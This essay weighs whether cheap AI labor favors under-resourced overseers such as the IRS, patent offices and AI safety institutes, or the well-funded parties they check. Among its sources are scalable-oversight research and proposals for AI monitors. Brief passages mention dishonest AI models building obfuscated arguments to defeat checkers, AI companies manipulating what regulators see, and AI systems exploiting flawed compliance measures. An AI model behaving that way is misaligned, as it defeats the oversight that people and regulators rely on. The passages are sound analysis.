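# Does Cheap AI Labor Favor Under-Resourced Overseers or the Well-Funded Parties They Oversee?

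## What is being compared, and how to tell whether a gap has narrowed

Specialized public bodies check whether companies and individuals pay the tax they owe, deserve the patents they seek and comply with competition law. These bodies usually have fewer staff and less money than the parties they check. Artificial intelligence (AI) lets both sides do much of their work cheaply, including reading files, searching records, drafting letters and running analyses. People who study enforcement disagree about who gains. A small agency might finally be able to read everything it receives, but a rich company might also send it far more to read. The same dispute extends to public oversight of the companies that build the most capable AI and own the best tools.

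One example is the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, and the large partnerships it oversees. A partnership generally pays no income tax itself but passes its profits and losses to its partners, who report them on their own returns. Those partners may themselves be partnerships, so one business can include hundreds of entities. *Tax Enforcement* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 20,052 partnerships with at least $100 million in assets and 100 partners in tax year 2019. More than 6,000 of them had 20 or more tiers of ownership. In some structures, income flows back into the partnership it came from. *The Spiderweb of Partnership Tax Structures* (Hess, Black and colleagues, 2025), which mapped the ownership of nearly all US partnerships from tax records, found that complex partnerships hire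 paid tax preparers more often than simple ones do.

The IRS program that examines these businesses had 1,079 employees in January 2025 and lost more than a fifth of them by the end of the year. That figure comes from TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the agency's watchdog. Between tax years 2011 and 2023, returns from partnerships with $10 million or more in assets rose from 140,577 to 334,686, while the share that the IRS examined fell from 2.7 percent to under 0.1 percent. (The last figure may have crept up since, because the IRS still had some months to open audits of those returns.)

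The IRS is also short of time. It generally has three years from filing to assess more tax, and GAO found that audits of large partnerships ended, on average, 1,090 days after the partnership filed, about five days before the limit. The average audit lasted 614 days but took only 345 hours of examiners' time, less than nine weeks of full-time work for one person. Some of the remaining time presumably goes to waiting for documents and replies, and some to the examiners' other cases. Cheaper labor might reduce the time spent on other cases, but it would not shorten the wait for documents and replies.

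An *overseer* is a body that checks others' conduct or claims on the public's behalf, such as a tax authority, patent office, competition agency or AI safety institute. The *target* is the party it checks: a taxpayer, patent applicant, merging company or AI developer. Most overseers do regulatory enforcement. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) takes this to include detecting, investigating and prosecuting breaches of the laws an agency administers. Patent examination fits this description slightly less well, because an applicant is asking for a right and has broken no rule.

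*Cheap AI labor* means reading, searching, drafting, coding and analysis done by AI at a small fraction of the cost of skilled staff. Overseers use it too. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025. *Resource asymmetry* is the difference in the money, staff, data and tools that the overseer and the target can devote to a dispute or review. Tools are included because, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues, regulated companies already work with technology that their regulators cannot match, which worsens the older imbalance. The *capability gap* is the difference in ability between the AI models available to the overseer and those available to the target.

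### Three measures that come apart

Claims that AI "levels the playing field" often conflate different quantities. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, separate the inputs to legal work (talent, hours, software) from its outputs (briefs, motions, contracts) and from the outcomes clients want (disputes resolved, rights protected). Overseers' work can be separated in a similar way. *Cost per task* is the price of reading one document or drafting one letter. *Relative spending* is what the overseer spends on a case compared with what the target spends. *Outcomes* are violations found, tax collected and bad patents refused.

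Cost per task can fall tenfold without any change in outcomes. Suppose 50 documents, scattered at random through a partnership's records, each expose one improper deduction. Preparing a document costs the partnership $10 in skilled labor, and reading one costs the agency the same. The partnership spends $1 million and hands over 100,000 documents. The agency has $100,000, so it reads 10,000 of them and can expect to find 5 of the 50. AI then cuts the cost per document to $1 for both. The agency can now read 100,000 documents, but if the partnership still spends $1 million, it hands over a million. The agency still reads only a tenth of them and can still expect to find 5 of the 50.

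| Situation | Cost per document | Agency's spending against target's | Deductions corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $10 | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| After AI, target enlarges the record | $1 | 1 to 10 | 5 |
| After AI, target keeps the record as it was | $1 | 1 to 1 | 50 |
| The same, but examiners have time to contest only 5 deductions | $1 | 1 to 1 | 5 |

In the last row, even relative spending has evened out, but the result is unchanged because of a *bottleneck*, a step that limits how many cases get finished however cheap the other steps become. The arithmetic assumes that the agency reads documents at random. A search tool that went straight to the revealing documents would make padding the record much less useful, and how well real tools do this is part of the disagreement.

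The *outcome gap* is the difference between what the overseer achieves and what it would achieve if it were as well resourced as the target. In the example, an agency with $1 million would have found all 50 deductions, so the gap is 45 deductions both before AI and after the partnership enlarges its record. In real cases, nobody can observe that better-funded agency, so researchers have to use proxies.

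Spending is a poor measure of effort. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026) point out in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* that the largest US law firms reported 13 percent more revenue in 2025 on nearly flat billable hours. All three work for micro1, a company that publishes tests of legal AI. They attribute the rise in revenue to cheaper providers drawing away the price-sensitive work, which leaves the premium firms with clients who will pay more. If so, a target's legal bill can rise while it buys the same amount of work, and the gap in spending can widen even if the gap in effort does not.

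Counts of enforcement results are also hard to interpret. Hess and colleagues found, in data for 2013 to 2015, that audits of complex partnerships were about 4 percent less likely than audits of simple ones to end in extra tax, but that the amounts were larger when they did. Counting successful audits and counting dollars would therefore rank the same enforcement effort differently, and the dollars assessed may not all be collected. Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer (1999) note in *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* that the party recorded as winning a lawsuit might have got the same result without suing. An overseer that becomes better at catching violations may also find fewer of them after a while, because it deters them.

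### Repeat players with small budgets

Much of the thinking about unequal opponents in law goes back to *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 paper in which the legal scholar Marc Galanter proposed looking at the parties before the rules. He distinguished *one-shotters*, who rarely use the courts, from *repeat players*, who handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one of them. For example, a person injured in a car accident is a one-shotter, while the insurance company is a repeat player. The insurer wrote the contract, kept the records, has specialists on hand and knows the court staff. It also has a reputation for toughness to protect, which makes its threats believable. Because it can absorb a loss in one case, it can aim for the best overall result across hundreds of claims.

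It can also "play for rules," in Galanter's phrase, by settling cases likely to produce a bad precedent and fighting those likely to produce a good one. A parent in a custody dispute wants the best result today and has no use for a favorable precedent.

Public enforcers are repeat players too. Galanter's chart of typical lawsuits treats a case between the IRS and a taxpayer as a repeat player against a one-shotter, and a case between a regulatory agency and firms in its industry as one between two repeat players. He adds that a taxpayer is not a pure one-shotter, since another tax bill comes the next year. The large partnership probably belongs nearer the second group, because its advisers deal with the IRS constantly even if the partnership does not. Galanter also warned against equating repeat players with the "haves." An overseer may have long experience, good records and a hand in shaping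 the rules, and still be short of staff.

Government also differs from other repeat players in other ways. A supplier can stop dealing with a customer they dislike, but nobody can stop dealing with the tax authority, so the informal pressures that keep business partners out of court work less well. Galanter also noted that what counts as a gain is less clear for a government unit than for a company. Grossman and colleagues, writing 25 years later, assumed that governments were more than an official kind of repeat player, and thought that if so, his scheme needed revising.

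Findings about individual litigants therefore apply only partly to overseers. Zhang and colleagues report that about 16.8 percent of federal civil cases outside the prisoner docket involved someone without a lawyer in fiscal 2025, after the share had stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 percent for nearly two decades. They read the rise as consistent with AI making it easier to draft one's own court papers. The rise shows a change in who files, but not whether outcomes changed. A tax agency also differs from these litigants because it already has the skill to draft a notice. It lacks staff hours, and unlike a defendant in a debt suit, it can choose which cases to spend them on. Evidence that AI increases the output of people who already have expertise is therefore more relevant to such an agency than evidence that AI supplies missing expertise.

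### The four fields

*E-discovery* is the exchange of electronic documents between opponents in a US lawsuit. Neither side need be an overseer, but the field has a long record of opponents using software to read each other's files. The party that holds the documents searches them, decides which ones answer the request and which it may withhold as privileged, and normally pays for that work. Curl and colleagues therefore describe it as acting as its adversary's agent. Each side can raise the other's costs, the requesting party by asking for too much and the producing party by handing over too much. The court sets the timetable, and whoever brings the claim must prove it, often from the opponent's files. Many lawyers now use *technology-assisted review* (TAR), software that learns from their labels which documents in a large collection are relevant or privileged.

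In a tax examination, the taxpayer holds the books, but the IRS can demand to see them. Each side pays for its own staff or advisers, and the IRS has to meet the deadline. If the dispute reaches court, the taxpayer generally has to show that the adjustment is wrong, but the IRS has to prove any allegation of fraud. The usual measure is the *no-change rate*, the share of closed examinations that end with no adjustment to the return. TIGTA notes that a high rate may indicate wasted effort.

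Patent examination reverses some of this. The applicant knows the invention best, but most of the evidence against it is public, in earlier patents and publications. The patent office must search that material, and its examiners have limited hours for each application. US law entitles the applicant to a patent unless the office can show a reason to refuse. A rejected applicant has some months to respond, can amend the claims, and can pay to try again.

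Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the antitrust agencies and wait, usually 30 days, before closing. During that time, the reviewing agency may issue a *second request*, which demands extensive documents and data and extends the wait. The companies hold this information and pay to produce it. Once they comply, the agency typically has another 30 days to read it. To block the deal, the agency must persuade a court that the merger may substantially lessen competition.

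*Frontier AI developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, answer to a newer and sparser set of overseers: government AI safety institutes, a few regulators with recent legal powers, and outside evaluators to whom the developers give access. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) reports that governments had not yet settled what information about AI they were entitled to see. They settled this long ago in older fields, which is why tax authorities can demand financial records and antitrust officials can subpoena commercial ones. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot even independently establish which systems a developer is running internally.

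### Who is supposed to gain

Optimists hold that cheap AI labor helps the under-resourced side most, because that side was short of labor. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field*, by Engstrom and Engstrom, rejects the similar view that legal technology is a "great leveler." They expect well-funded repeat players to pull further ahead, at least for some years, because those players hold confidential data on past settlements and can build the expertise to exploit it. Whether this argument applies to oversight depends on who holds the data: the IRS has everyone's tax returns, whereas an AI safety institute has mostly what developers choose to show it. Overseen companies can also use AI to carry out the tasks a regulation requires of them, such as documentation and reporting. This is called *automated compliance*, and it gives the overseer more to check.

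Curl and colleagues, who belong to neither camp, study what clients pay for legal results. They argue that cheaper work does not by itself make those results cheaper, because opponents respond to each other's productivity with more work and because judges and other human decision-makers can only work so fast. Applied to overseers, the argument implies that AI alone need not narrow or widen the outcome gap, and that much depends on who pays for review, who faces a deadline and who has to prove the case.

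## The case that cheap AI labor helps under-resourced overseers

The optimistic case rests on three premises: overseers are shorter on labor than the parties they oversee, they examine only a fraction of what they could, and catching a false claim usually takes less work than making one that survives scrutiny. Few people have argued for all three together. Some of the best support comes from writers concerned with other things, such as the cost of regulation to startups or the reliability of AI research assistants.

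### Who is short of labor

Cheap AI labor most helps the overseers that couldn't afford enough labor before. The IRS, for example, leaves nearly all large partnerships unexamined and could use a lot of cheap reading and analysis. In Lawfare's *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, the legal researchers Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier write that many agencies lack the resources to hold delinquent companies to account, and that companies commonly file inaccurate or outdated data.

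The largest targets have no such shortage. In *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026), a podcast hosted by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, Frazier says that companies like Google and Meta often have hundreds of lawyers following new regulation, at a cost that is trivial next to their revenue. Frazier was explaining why rules burden startups more, but if legal work costs these companies so little relative to their revenue, they have presumably already bought most of what they can use.

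Nicholas Caputo applies similar reasoning to Congress in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. Congressional staffs are small, and the agencies they oversee produce most of the records. Caputo proposes a system that would let staff ask plain-language questions about the whole record behind a regulation, such as which assumptions drive a cost estimate and how the conclusion would change under different ones. Well-funded groups already dominate public comments on proposed rules, but Caputo thinks ordinary participants might still gain more from AI, because the well-funded "are starting from a much higher baseline."

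Optimists can argue that AI labor helps overseers more than targets, even if targets also use it to do more work, as Curl and colleagues expect of opponents in court. A partnership already knows what its own records contain, so it learns little from having AI read them, whereas the agency learns new information. This argument is weaker for drafting, since a target can always use AI to write another letter.

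A government might also respond to the savings by cutting the overseer's budget. Caputo observes that federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI just as the government was shrinking its expert workforce, and concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee agencies if they don't want to. The labor-shortage premise applies only to overseers that keep the hours they save. If the premise is right, those overseers should finish more cases per employee, especially where staff time had limited their output, while targets spend about as many hours per case as before. A jump in the targets' hours soon after the overseer adopts AI would be evidence against the premise.

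### From samples to full coverage

The IRS audits so few large partnerships that one with an improper deduction can reasonably expect nobody to check it. Cheap AI labor could make a check more likely. According to Rob Robinson's summary, *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on AI in government, predicts that real-time monitoring will replace periodic audits, with AI agents detecting violations as they occur. Private auditors may be partway there. Reyes (2026), in *The profession has embraced AI in audit. Governance is the next frontier*, reports that audit firms already analyze complete sets of transactions, though Reyes works for MindBridge, which sells software for this.

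Full coverage matters most because it deters cheating. People who expect to be caught have less reason to cheat, so an overseer could improve the behavior of targets it never contacts. The size of this effect depends on the chance of being caught, the penalty, and what happens after the software flags a case. A program could score every large partnership's tax return, but an examiner would still have to open, argue and close each suspicious case. At first, though, full coverage mainly helps an overseer choose its cases better.

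A harder objection to answer is that the target decides what goes into the record. *An Economy of AI Agents* notes that financial firms tend to game regulators' stress tests, and that AI companies might have considerable room to manipulate what they share. Cheap AI labor lets an overseer read every record, but that achieves little if the records have been falsified. Optimists have two answers. The first is that an overseer can compare data from several sources, such as what a partnership reports and what its partners report, so a lie has to be consistent across all of them. The second is that targets' work becomes easier to check as they hand it to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that AI systems generate extensive logs and written reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than the same work done by people. AI agents can also be monitored continuously, which few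 employees would accept. Both answers assume that the overseer has a legal right to the data, as tax authorities mostly do.

If this argument is right, the no-change rate (the share of audits that end with no change to the return) should fall, because examiners would spend less time on clean returns. Violations should later become rarer, once taxpayers notice the closer scrutiny. If coverage rises but the no-change rate stays the same, either the tools are selecting the wrong returns or the records don't contain evidence of the violations.

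### Checking a claim and faking one

Solving a Sudoku takes a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) finds a similar imbalance when AI systems research questions on the web. Identifying an obscure video game from a list of clues takes many searches, while confirming a proposed answer takes a few, and the difference grows as the questions get harder. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a team of AI agents for complex research that uses this imbalance. Its checking agents receive one claim with its evidence and try to find flaws in it, which takes less work than writing the report. Because the advantage comes from the task, it does not require a bigger model.

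Fraud should work the same way. A false account of a transaction has to agree with the contract, the bank records and the dates on the emails, and the examiner needs to find only one contradiction.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this argument. In one motivating example, an AI model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and reports which laws the company broke. Paying an expert to reread everything would cost too much. In the paper's method, the model first commits to an answer for every small judgment behind its conclusion, such as whether a particular invoice is genuine. A much weaker checker then tests whether the conclusion follows from those answers and compares a random few of them with the truth.

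This works if the conclusion is *robust*, meaning that it would stay the same even if a small share ε of the answers were wrong. A false conclusion then requires more than that share of the answers to be false, so the checker can expect to find a false answer within about 1/ε random draws, however long the record is. If ε is 5 percent, 60 draws catch a false conclusion about 95 percent of the time. Guan and colleagues tested the method by replacing the human judge with a program that recognizes handwritten digits. In the median run, the checker consulted this program about 76 times, on computations with up to 67 million such judgments.

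Enforcement seldom meets these conditions. The checker must be able to reset the model to a saved state between questions, so that the model cannot fit its answers to the earlier ones. A checker can do this with an AI model on its own machine but not with a taxpayer's lawyers. Many violations also make up too small a part of the record for random sampling to find easily. In the earlier example, where 50 documents out of 100,000 exposed an improper deduction, an examiner would have to draw about 2,000 documents at random to expect to find one of them. Such cases require reading everything, so the easier-to-check argument depends on the full-coverage one. Guan and colleagues also mention *obfuscated arguments*, in which a dishonest AI model builds an argument whose flaw even a capable opponent struggles to find. A partnership with 20 tiers of owners may make a violation similarly hard to find.

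Critics add that people can use AI to produce fakes in bulk. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues that better AI lets one person produce many plausible scientific papers with little effort, but someone still has to check each one separately. The optimists' reply should hold up better in tax than in patents, because a partnership files one return a year however easy returns become to write, while nothing similar limits the number of patent applications.

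Checking work is also not always easier than doing it. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, argues that checking is easy only where a bounded check exists. Deciding whether someone chose the right model for a problem takes about as much competence as choosing one. Overseers face both kinds of task. Matching a deduction to an invoice is a bounded check, and finding an earlier patent that describes the same invention is more or less one too, but predicting how a merger will affect prices is not. If the premise is right, AI should help overseers a lot with the bounded tasks and much less with forecasts and valuations.

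Another risk is that an AI checker may share the weaknesses of the system it checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) warns that such a checker will miss the same errors, so more work appears verified than actually is. A checker from a different developer may help, and it need not always be stronger. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that on a broad knowledge test, models of equal size from different families checked each other as well as a much stronger model did. On open-ended factual questions, the stronger checker did better.

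### When compliance becomes cheap too

An overseer can read only what its targets produce, and legislators hesitate to demand more when producing it is expensive. California estimated the initial cost of complying with its consumer privacy law at about $55 billion. In *Toward Compliance Zero* (2025), Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm predicts that AI will push compliance costs "so close to zero" that most regulations should count as imposing no compliance burden.

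The forecast covers only the compliance burden, which Ohm defines as the work of interpreting rules, assessing risks, keeping records and writing reports. This excludes whatever a rule makes an organization do differently, such as a police force giving up facial recognition. Ohm's main evidence is a review of the EU's AI Act, whose duties consist largely of technical documentation, summaries of data and instructions for users, all of which language models can at least partly produce. Ohm calls this a "back-of-the-envelope analysis," and it includes no measured savings. Ohm also lists exceptions, such as rules that require a board to deliberate or a company to consult the public, and warns that lawmakers might respond to free compliance by writing rules too complex for people to understand.

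O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, share the general expectation but think the remaining costs will be larger. They also ask what lawmakers should do in the meantime. The tasks they expect to become cheap include testing AI models for dangerous abilities, probing them for flaws, tracking changes in the law, training employees, filing transparency reports and answering regulators' letters. They don't expect the same of guarding a data center, which is physical work, running tests that by definition require human testers, or complying with a rule that makes a company wait six months before releasing a model.

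To avoid regulating too early, they propose an *automatability trigger*, a clause that brings a law into force only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply and accurately. Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, AI models that would substantially help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed with these properties:

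- it wrongly flags no more than 1 percent of the models outside the law and misses no more than 1 percent of those the law covers;
- every regulated firm can buy it on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- it produces a readable summary for human review.

The numbers are placeholders, but they show why the human review matters. If one model in a hundred were dangerous, a test that just met the standard would flag as many harmless models as dangerous ones. At $10,000 a test, an agency with $1 million could examine 100 models itself, provided it could get access to them.

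A trigger can also come too late. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that dangerous abilities might arrive before the tools to automate compliance, and that an administration hostile to regulation could decline to make the finding. On the podcast, Frazier suggested a backstop under which the law would take effect after a fixed period, such as three years, whether or not the tools existed. Rozenshtein asked why technology companies would build a tool that would subject them to regulation. O'Keefe answered that somebody would build it for the money, probably on top of an existing model, and that antitrust law would forbid companies from agreeing not to build it.

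Once an approved tool exists, a firm's proper use of it could be evidence of compliance. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that regulators might inspect firms that use the tool properly less often, or presume in an enforcement case that they complied unless the agency shows otherwise. Firms that gave the tool false or incomplete information would lose this protection. Less frequent inspections would free scarce staff to focus on other firms. A presumption of compliance is less clearly helpful to overseers, because they would have to prove that the tool was wrong.

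Rozenshtein also raised Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Companies might learn to pass the tool's checks without serving the rule's purpose. Frazier replied that automated compliance offers no special reward for a good score, so firms have little reason to change their behavior. This reply does not fit well with the proposal to reward firms with fewer inspections. O'Keefe conceded that AI systems might exploit a flawed measure more aggressively than people do.

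O'Keefe and Frazier argue that automated compliance works best if regulators automate as well. With people on the regulator's side, O'Keefe said, "you're kind of playing half court tennis." If both sides automate, a company's AI could ask the regulator's AI for guidance and get an answer in seconds instead of months. Nay and Paredes (2025), in *How Regulators Can Use AI*, describe government-run agents that would review a planned activity within minutes and report whether it appeared to comply or needed human review. O'Keefe and Frazier present automating the regulator as a gain in efficiency, but for an understaffed overseer it is closer to a necessity, because cheap compliance would otherwise leave the same people with more filings to read. Automation could also be dangerous if it replaces civil servants, who, as LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* points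 out, have their own duty to the law and are one of the main checks on the executive branch.

### Gooen's watchers

In *A Case for Superhuman Governance, using AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ozzie Gooen proposes using AI to monitor the people in charge. Gooen asks how anyone could ensure, with 99.99 percent reliability, that a team of 20 people never takes a bribe or intentionally deceives. Human supervision alone seems unlikely to achieve this, partly because few leaders would agree to constant surveillance by other people. An AI system could watch their communications and report serious misconduct while keeping the rest private. The system could be fairly weak, which would make it easier to test and control. Gooen also expects human and AI reviewers to fail in different ways, so few deceptions would get past both.

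Gooen then describes how such oversight might grow. A government lets AI companies build more powerful systems only if they meet a demanding standard of integrity. The companies, which have the best engineers and models, develop monitoring tools in order to qualify. Regulators and outside auditors use those tools to check the companies, and they revise the standard. The overseers would thus benefit from the companies' advantage in technology. Gooen adds that independent auditors with technical skill and an adversarial mandate would have to test the tools, because companies might otherwise deceive the auditors or themselves.

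The post is a sketch, and its reliability figures are goals rather than measured results. Gooen responded to the worry that people will trust such tools too much by saying that developers must be candid about the tools' limits. One commenter thought that a corrupt official could hide behind an apparently neutral algorithm. Another argued that large organizations already ignore simple, cheap ways of making better decisions, so the obstacle is political rather than technological. Gooen largely agreed that organizations would need outside pressure, and hoped that regulation of AI companies would provide it.

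## The case that it helps the well-funded parties they oversee

Gooen's plan depends on the companies' best tools reaching the people who oversee those companies. Engstrom and Engstrom, who examined three kinds of legal technology already used in US litigation, expect the most powerful tools to stay with whichever side was already ahead. They are cautiously hopeful about TAR, software that sorts documents, but pessimistic about tools that price and predict claims.

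A machine-learning tool rarely works well unless somebody supplies data, labels examples and keeps adjusting the settings. In litigation, the scarcest data are the terms of past settlements. About half of the injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit, and many of the rest leave only a notice of dismissal in the court file. The Engstroms quote the legal scholar Stephen Yeazell, who observed that Americans can easily look up the price of a ten-year-old car but not of a broken leg. A large insurer knows roughly what a broken leg costs because it has paid for so many, and it can afford the engineers to turn records of those payments into software. It also has little reason to share the software, which is most valuable when the opponent lacks it.

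This is a partial answer to the optimists' point that the largest companies have already bought nearly all the legal work they can use. More hours from lawyers would not have given those companies a reliable forecast of what thousands of cases will cost.

### Colossus

Colossus is a program that insurers use to price injury claims, mostly from car accidents. Allstate first used it in the 1990s, and most large US property and casualty insurers have used it since. It relies on about 10,000 rules and is much older than today's AI models. Before Colossus, a claims adjuster would add up the victim's medical bills and other expenses, multiply the total by a fixed number (often two or three), and correct the result from experience. With Colossus, the process works like this:

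1. The adjuster answers a long series of questions about the injury, treatment, prognosis and lost wages. Fault becomes either "clear" or "unclear." The adjuster also enters the names of the claimant's lawyer and doctor.
2. The program compares the answers with its database and scores the severity of the claim in points.
3. It converts the points into a recommended range of dollars, using settings particular to that insurer.
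4. The adjuster negotiates within the range. At some insurers, offering more requires a supervisor's approval.

The third step gives an insurer the most room to lower its payments. The Engstroms collected allegations that some insurers left large settlements and jury verdicts out of the data, while others lowered every result by 10 to 20 percent. A former Allstate manager who helped set up the database for Kentucky testified about instructions to omit settlements above $50,000 and jury awards. Mark Romano, who co-wrote a report on such software for the Consumer Federation of America (2012), said its sellers privately admitted that it appealed to insurers because they could "dial down claims' payments to thousands of consumers at a time."

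McKinsey, the consulting firm that helped Allstate introduce its Colossus-based program, later found that payments on claims priced this way had fallen by about 20 percent. That figure covers one insurer and doesn't separate the possible causes. The Engstroms think Colossus probably reduced payments on fraudulent or inflated claims, which may explain part of the drop. Allstate had also stopped compromising on minor injuries from crashes that did little damage to the car, a policy that required money and patience but no software. It forced more small claims to trial and made lawyers wary of taking them.

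Claimants' lawyers could have jointly rejected the low offers but didn't. In 2005 the median jury award in a car accident case was about $17,000, which left the lawyer with roughly $5,500, too little to justify many trials against a rich opponent. Some firms had no capacity to try cases, and many clients needed the money soon. Allstate therefore only needed to offer a little more than the claimant could expect to gain by fighting, and didn't need to estimate the claim's true value.

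### Settling the losers and fighting the winners

Walmart worked with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation to develop a set of tools that the Engstroms call the "Walmart Suite." The tools handle recurring disputes, such as employment complaints and customers' falls in stores. One part drafts routine court papers. LegalMation says that a large law firm used its tools in 5,000 employment disputes and cut the time spent on the first papers from six to eight hours per case to less than one. This drafting is ordinary cheap AI labor, and a plaintiff's lawyer could buy a similar tool.

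The other part predicts how a case will end and what it will cost to fight, based partly on who the plaintiff's lawyer is. These predictions draw on records of earlier cases and legal bills that only a frequent defendant has. A good forecast lets the company quickly settle the cases it would probably lose and take to judgment the ones it would win. The Engstroms call this the "litigation of losers," because mostly weak claims reach a judge. In 1974, Galanter predicted that repeat players would behave this way, and the software should let them do it more accurately.

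This also shapes later law. Suppose a store faces 100 similar injury claims, and juries would award an average of $100,000 for each of the 50 strong ones and $20,000 for each of the 50 weak ones. If the store can't tell them apart and a random few go to trial, the average public award will be about $60,000. If it can identify the strong ones and settles them all, the average will be $20,000. In many US states, judges decide whether a new award is reasonable by looking at past awards for similar injuries, so the lower figure will weigh against a large award for the next badly injured customer. Settlements should fall too, since both sides base their offers on the likely trial result. Appeals courts likewise make precedents from the cases that reach them.

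It is unclear how far this has already happened. Much of the public information about the Suite comes from the companies that made it, and the Engstroms do not measure its effect on the law. They report that plaintiffs won 70 percent of federal civil cases litigated to judgment in 1985 and have won 40 percent or fewer in recent decades, but they list many other possible causes of the decline, including a different mix of cases and court decisions that favor defendants. They also concede that a defendant with better information sometimes gains by sharing it, because a plaintiff who learns that their claim is weak may accept a modest settlement.

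### Why government adopts AI more slowly

An overseer that can afford a good tool may still wait a long time to use it. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argued that the US government was falling behind business in using AI and would probably fall further behind. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, buy software through complicated procedures and run old computer systems that hold sensitive data. Officials also have little to gain from trying something new and risk blame if it fails. Companies often get early access to new models, and the profits and experience they gain from one generation of AI help them use the next.

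Vaintrob adds that a fixed delay matters more as progress speeds up, but this depends on the task. Once a model can reliably match invoices to deductions, a better one adds little, so an agency that gets the first model a year late loses only a year of using it. Being a year behind is more serious when the party it oversees uses a newer model to design transactions that the agency's older one can't untangle.

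Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) details these obstacles. Cloud services go through a federal security review called FedRAMP, which relies on one large package of documents at the start. An agency must also authorize each system it runs, and a major change usually means another security assessment, so the rules suit software that rarely changes. Agencies begin planning their budgets a year and a half before the fiscal year starts, and the models they had in mind may be obsolete by then. Pay is relatively low and hiring is slow. From the start of 2025 until the study appeared in April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

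Agencies reported about five times as many AI uses in 2025 as in 2023, but nearly 60 percent of the uses whose status Brookings could determine were still pilots or had not reached deployment. The average large agency reported 211 uses and the average small one about five, so small overseers may have gained little so far.

Newer survey evidence makes the gap look smaller than Vaintrob feared. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, by Makridis, reports that in late 2025 Gallup found 43 percent of public employees and 41 percent of private ones using AI at work at least a few times a year. In the public sector, 21 percent used it frequently, compared with 25 percent in the private sector. But the private sector includes many people who work in shops and factories, whereas overseers mostly face office workers. In finance, 40 percent of employees used AI frequently. Fifty-three percent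 of private employees also said their organization had a clear AI strategy, compared with 37 percent of public employees. These figures are somewhat dated, since Gallup found that 32 percent of all US employees used AI at least a few times a week by August 2026. The survey figures also don't distinguish an examiner who uses a chatbot to polish emails from one who uses AI to trace money through 20 tiers of partnerships.

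Agencies can also lose a tool for political reasons. In early 2026, after a dispute with the AI developer Anthropic over military uses of its models, President Trump banned its products across the government, and agencies began dropping them. *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (Alder, 2026) reports that a federal judge, who had already suspended the measures, found in August that they violated the Constitution. An agency that had built its reviews around those models would have had to find a replacement in the meantime.

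Government control of access can help federal overseers too. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic's most powerful model returned in July only to US-based organizations that the federal government had approved. Under such a rule, a federal agency could have a better model than the company it is checking, but a European competition authority would have had no access.

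### What the extra money buys

Even when both sides have the same model, the richer side can use it more. Until October 2026, federal agencies could get Anthropic's models for $1 per user. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new agreement gives agencies a 40 percent discount but charges by the amount of text the models process. OpenAI had made the same switch a month earlier. An agency that uses the models to read ten times as many documents will now pay roughly ten times as much. Analysts at the research firm Gartner warn that such bills are hard to predict, which is awkward for an agency whose budget was set long before.

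The value of extra AI use depends on the task. Say an estate owes tax on a building, and reasonable assumptions give values spread evenly between $80 million and $120 million. A single analysis would, on average, give $100 million. If the estate runs nine analyses with independently chosen assumptions and keeps the lowest, it can expect a value of about $84 million. With 99 analyses, it can expect about $80.4 million. The first eight extra analyses lower the expected value by $16 million, and the next 90 lower it by less than $4 million. When each analysis required weeks of an appraiser's time, perhaps only the estate could afford nine. Now the tax authority can afford them too, and can show the court how unusual the estate's figure is. For this kind of work, cheap AI labor makes a large budget less of an advantage.

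Expert witnesses are harder to replace with AI, because in court a person generally has to present the valuation and defend it under questioning. A company that saves money on reading and drafting can spend it on more experts, better-known ones, and more time to look for weaknesses in the overseer's analysis. The overseer may not even have enough people to check its own AI's work. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of staff cuts. If an agency sends out findings that nobody has checked, a well-funded target can easily contest them.

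### When the opponent is an agency

Insurers used Colossus against individuals who needed money, had no access to the insurer's records and could not coordinate. An agency has fewer of these weaknesses. It can demand records, and although it can afford only so many trials, it can fight a $17,000 case at a loss if the precedent will help in thousands of others. State regulators investigated Allstate's use of Colossus, and in 2010 the company agreed to a $10 million settlement and to changes in how it used and tuned the program, which no claimant's lawyer could have achieved alone.

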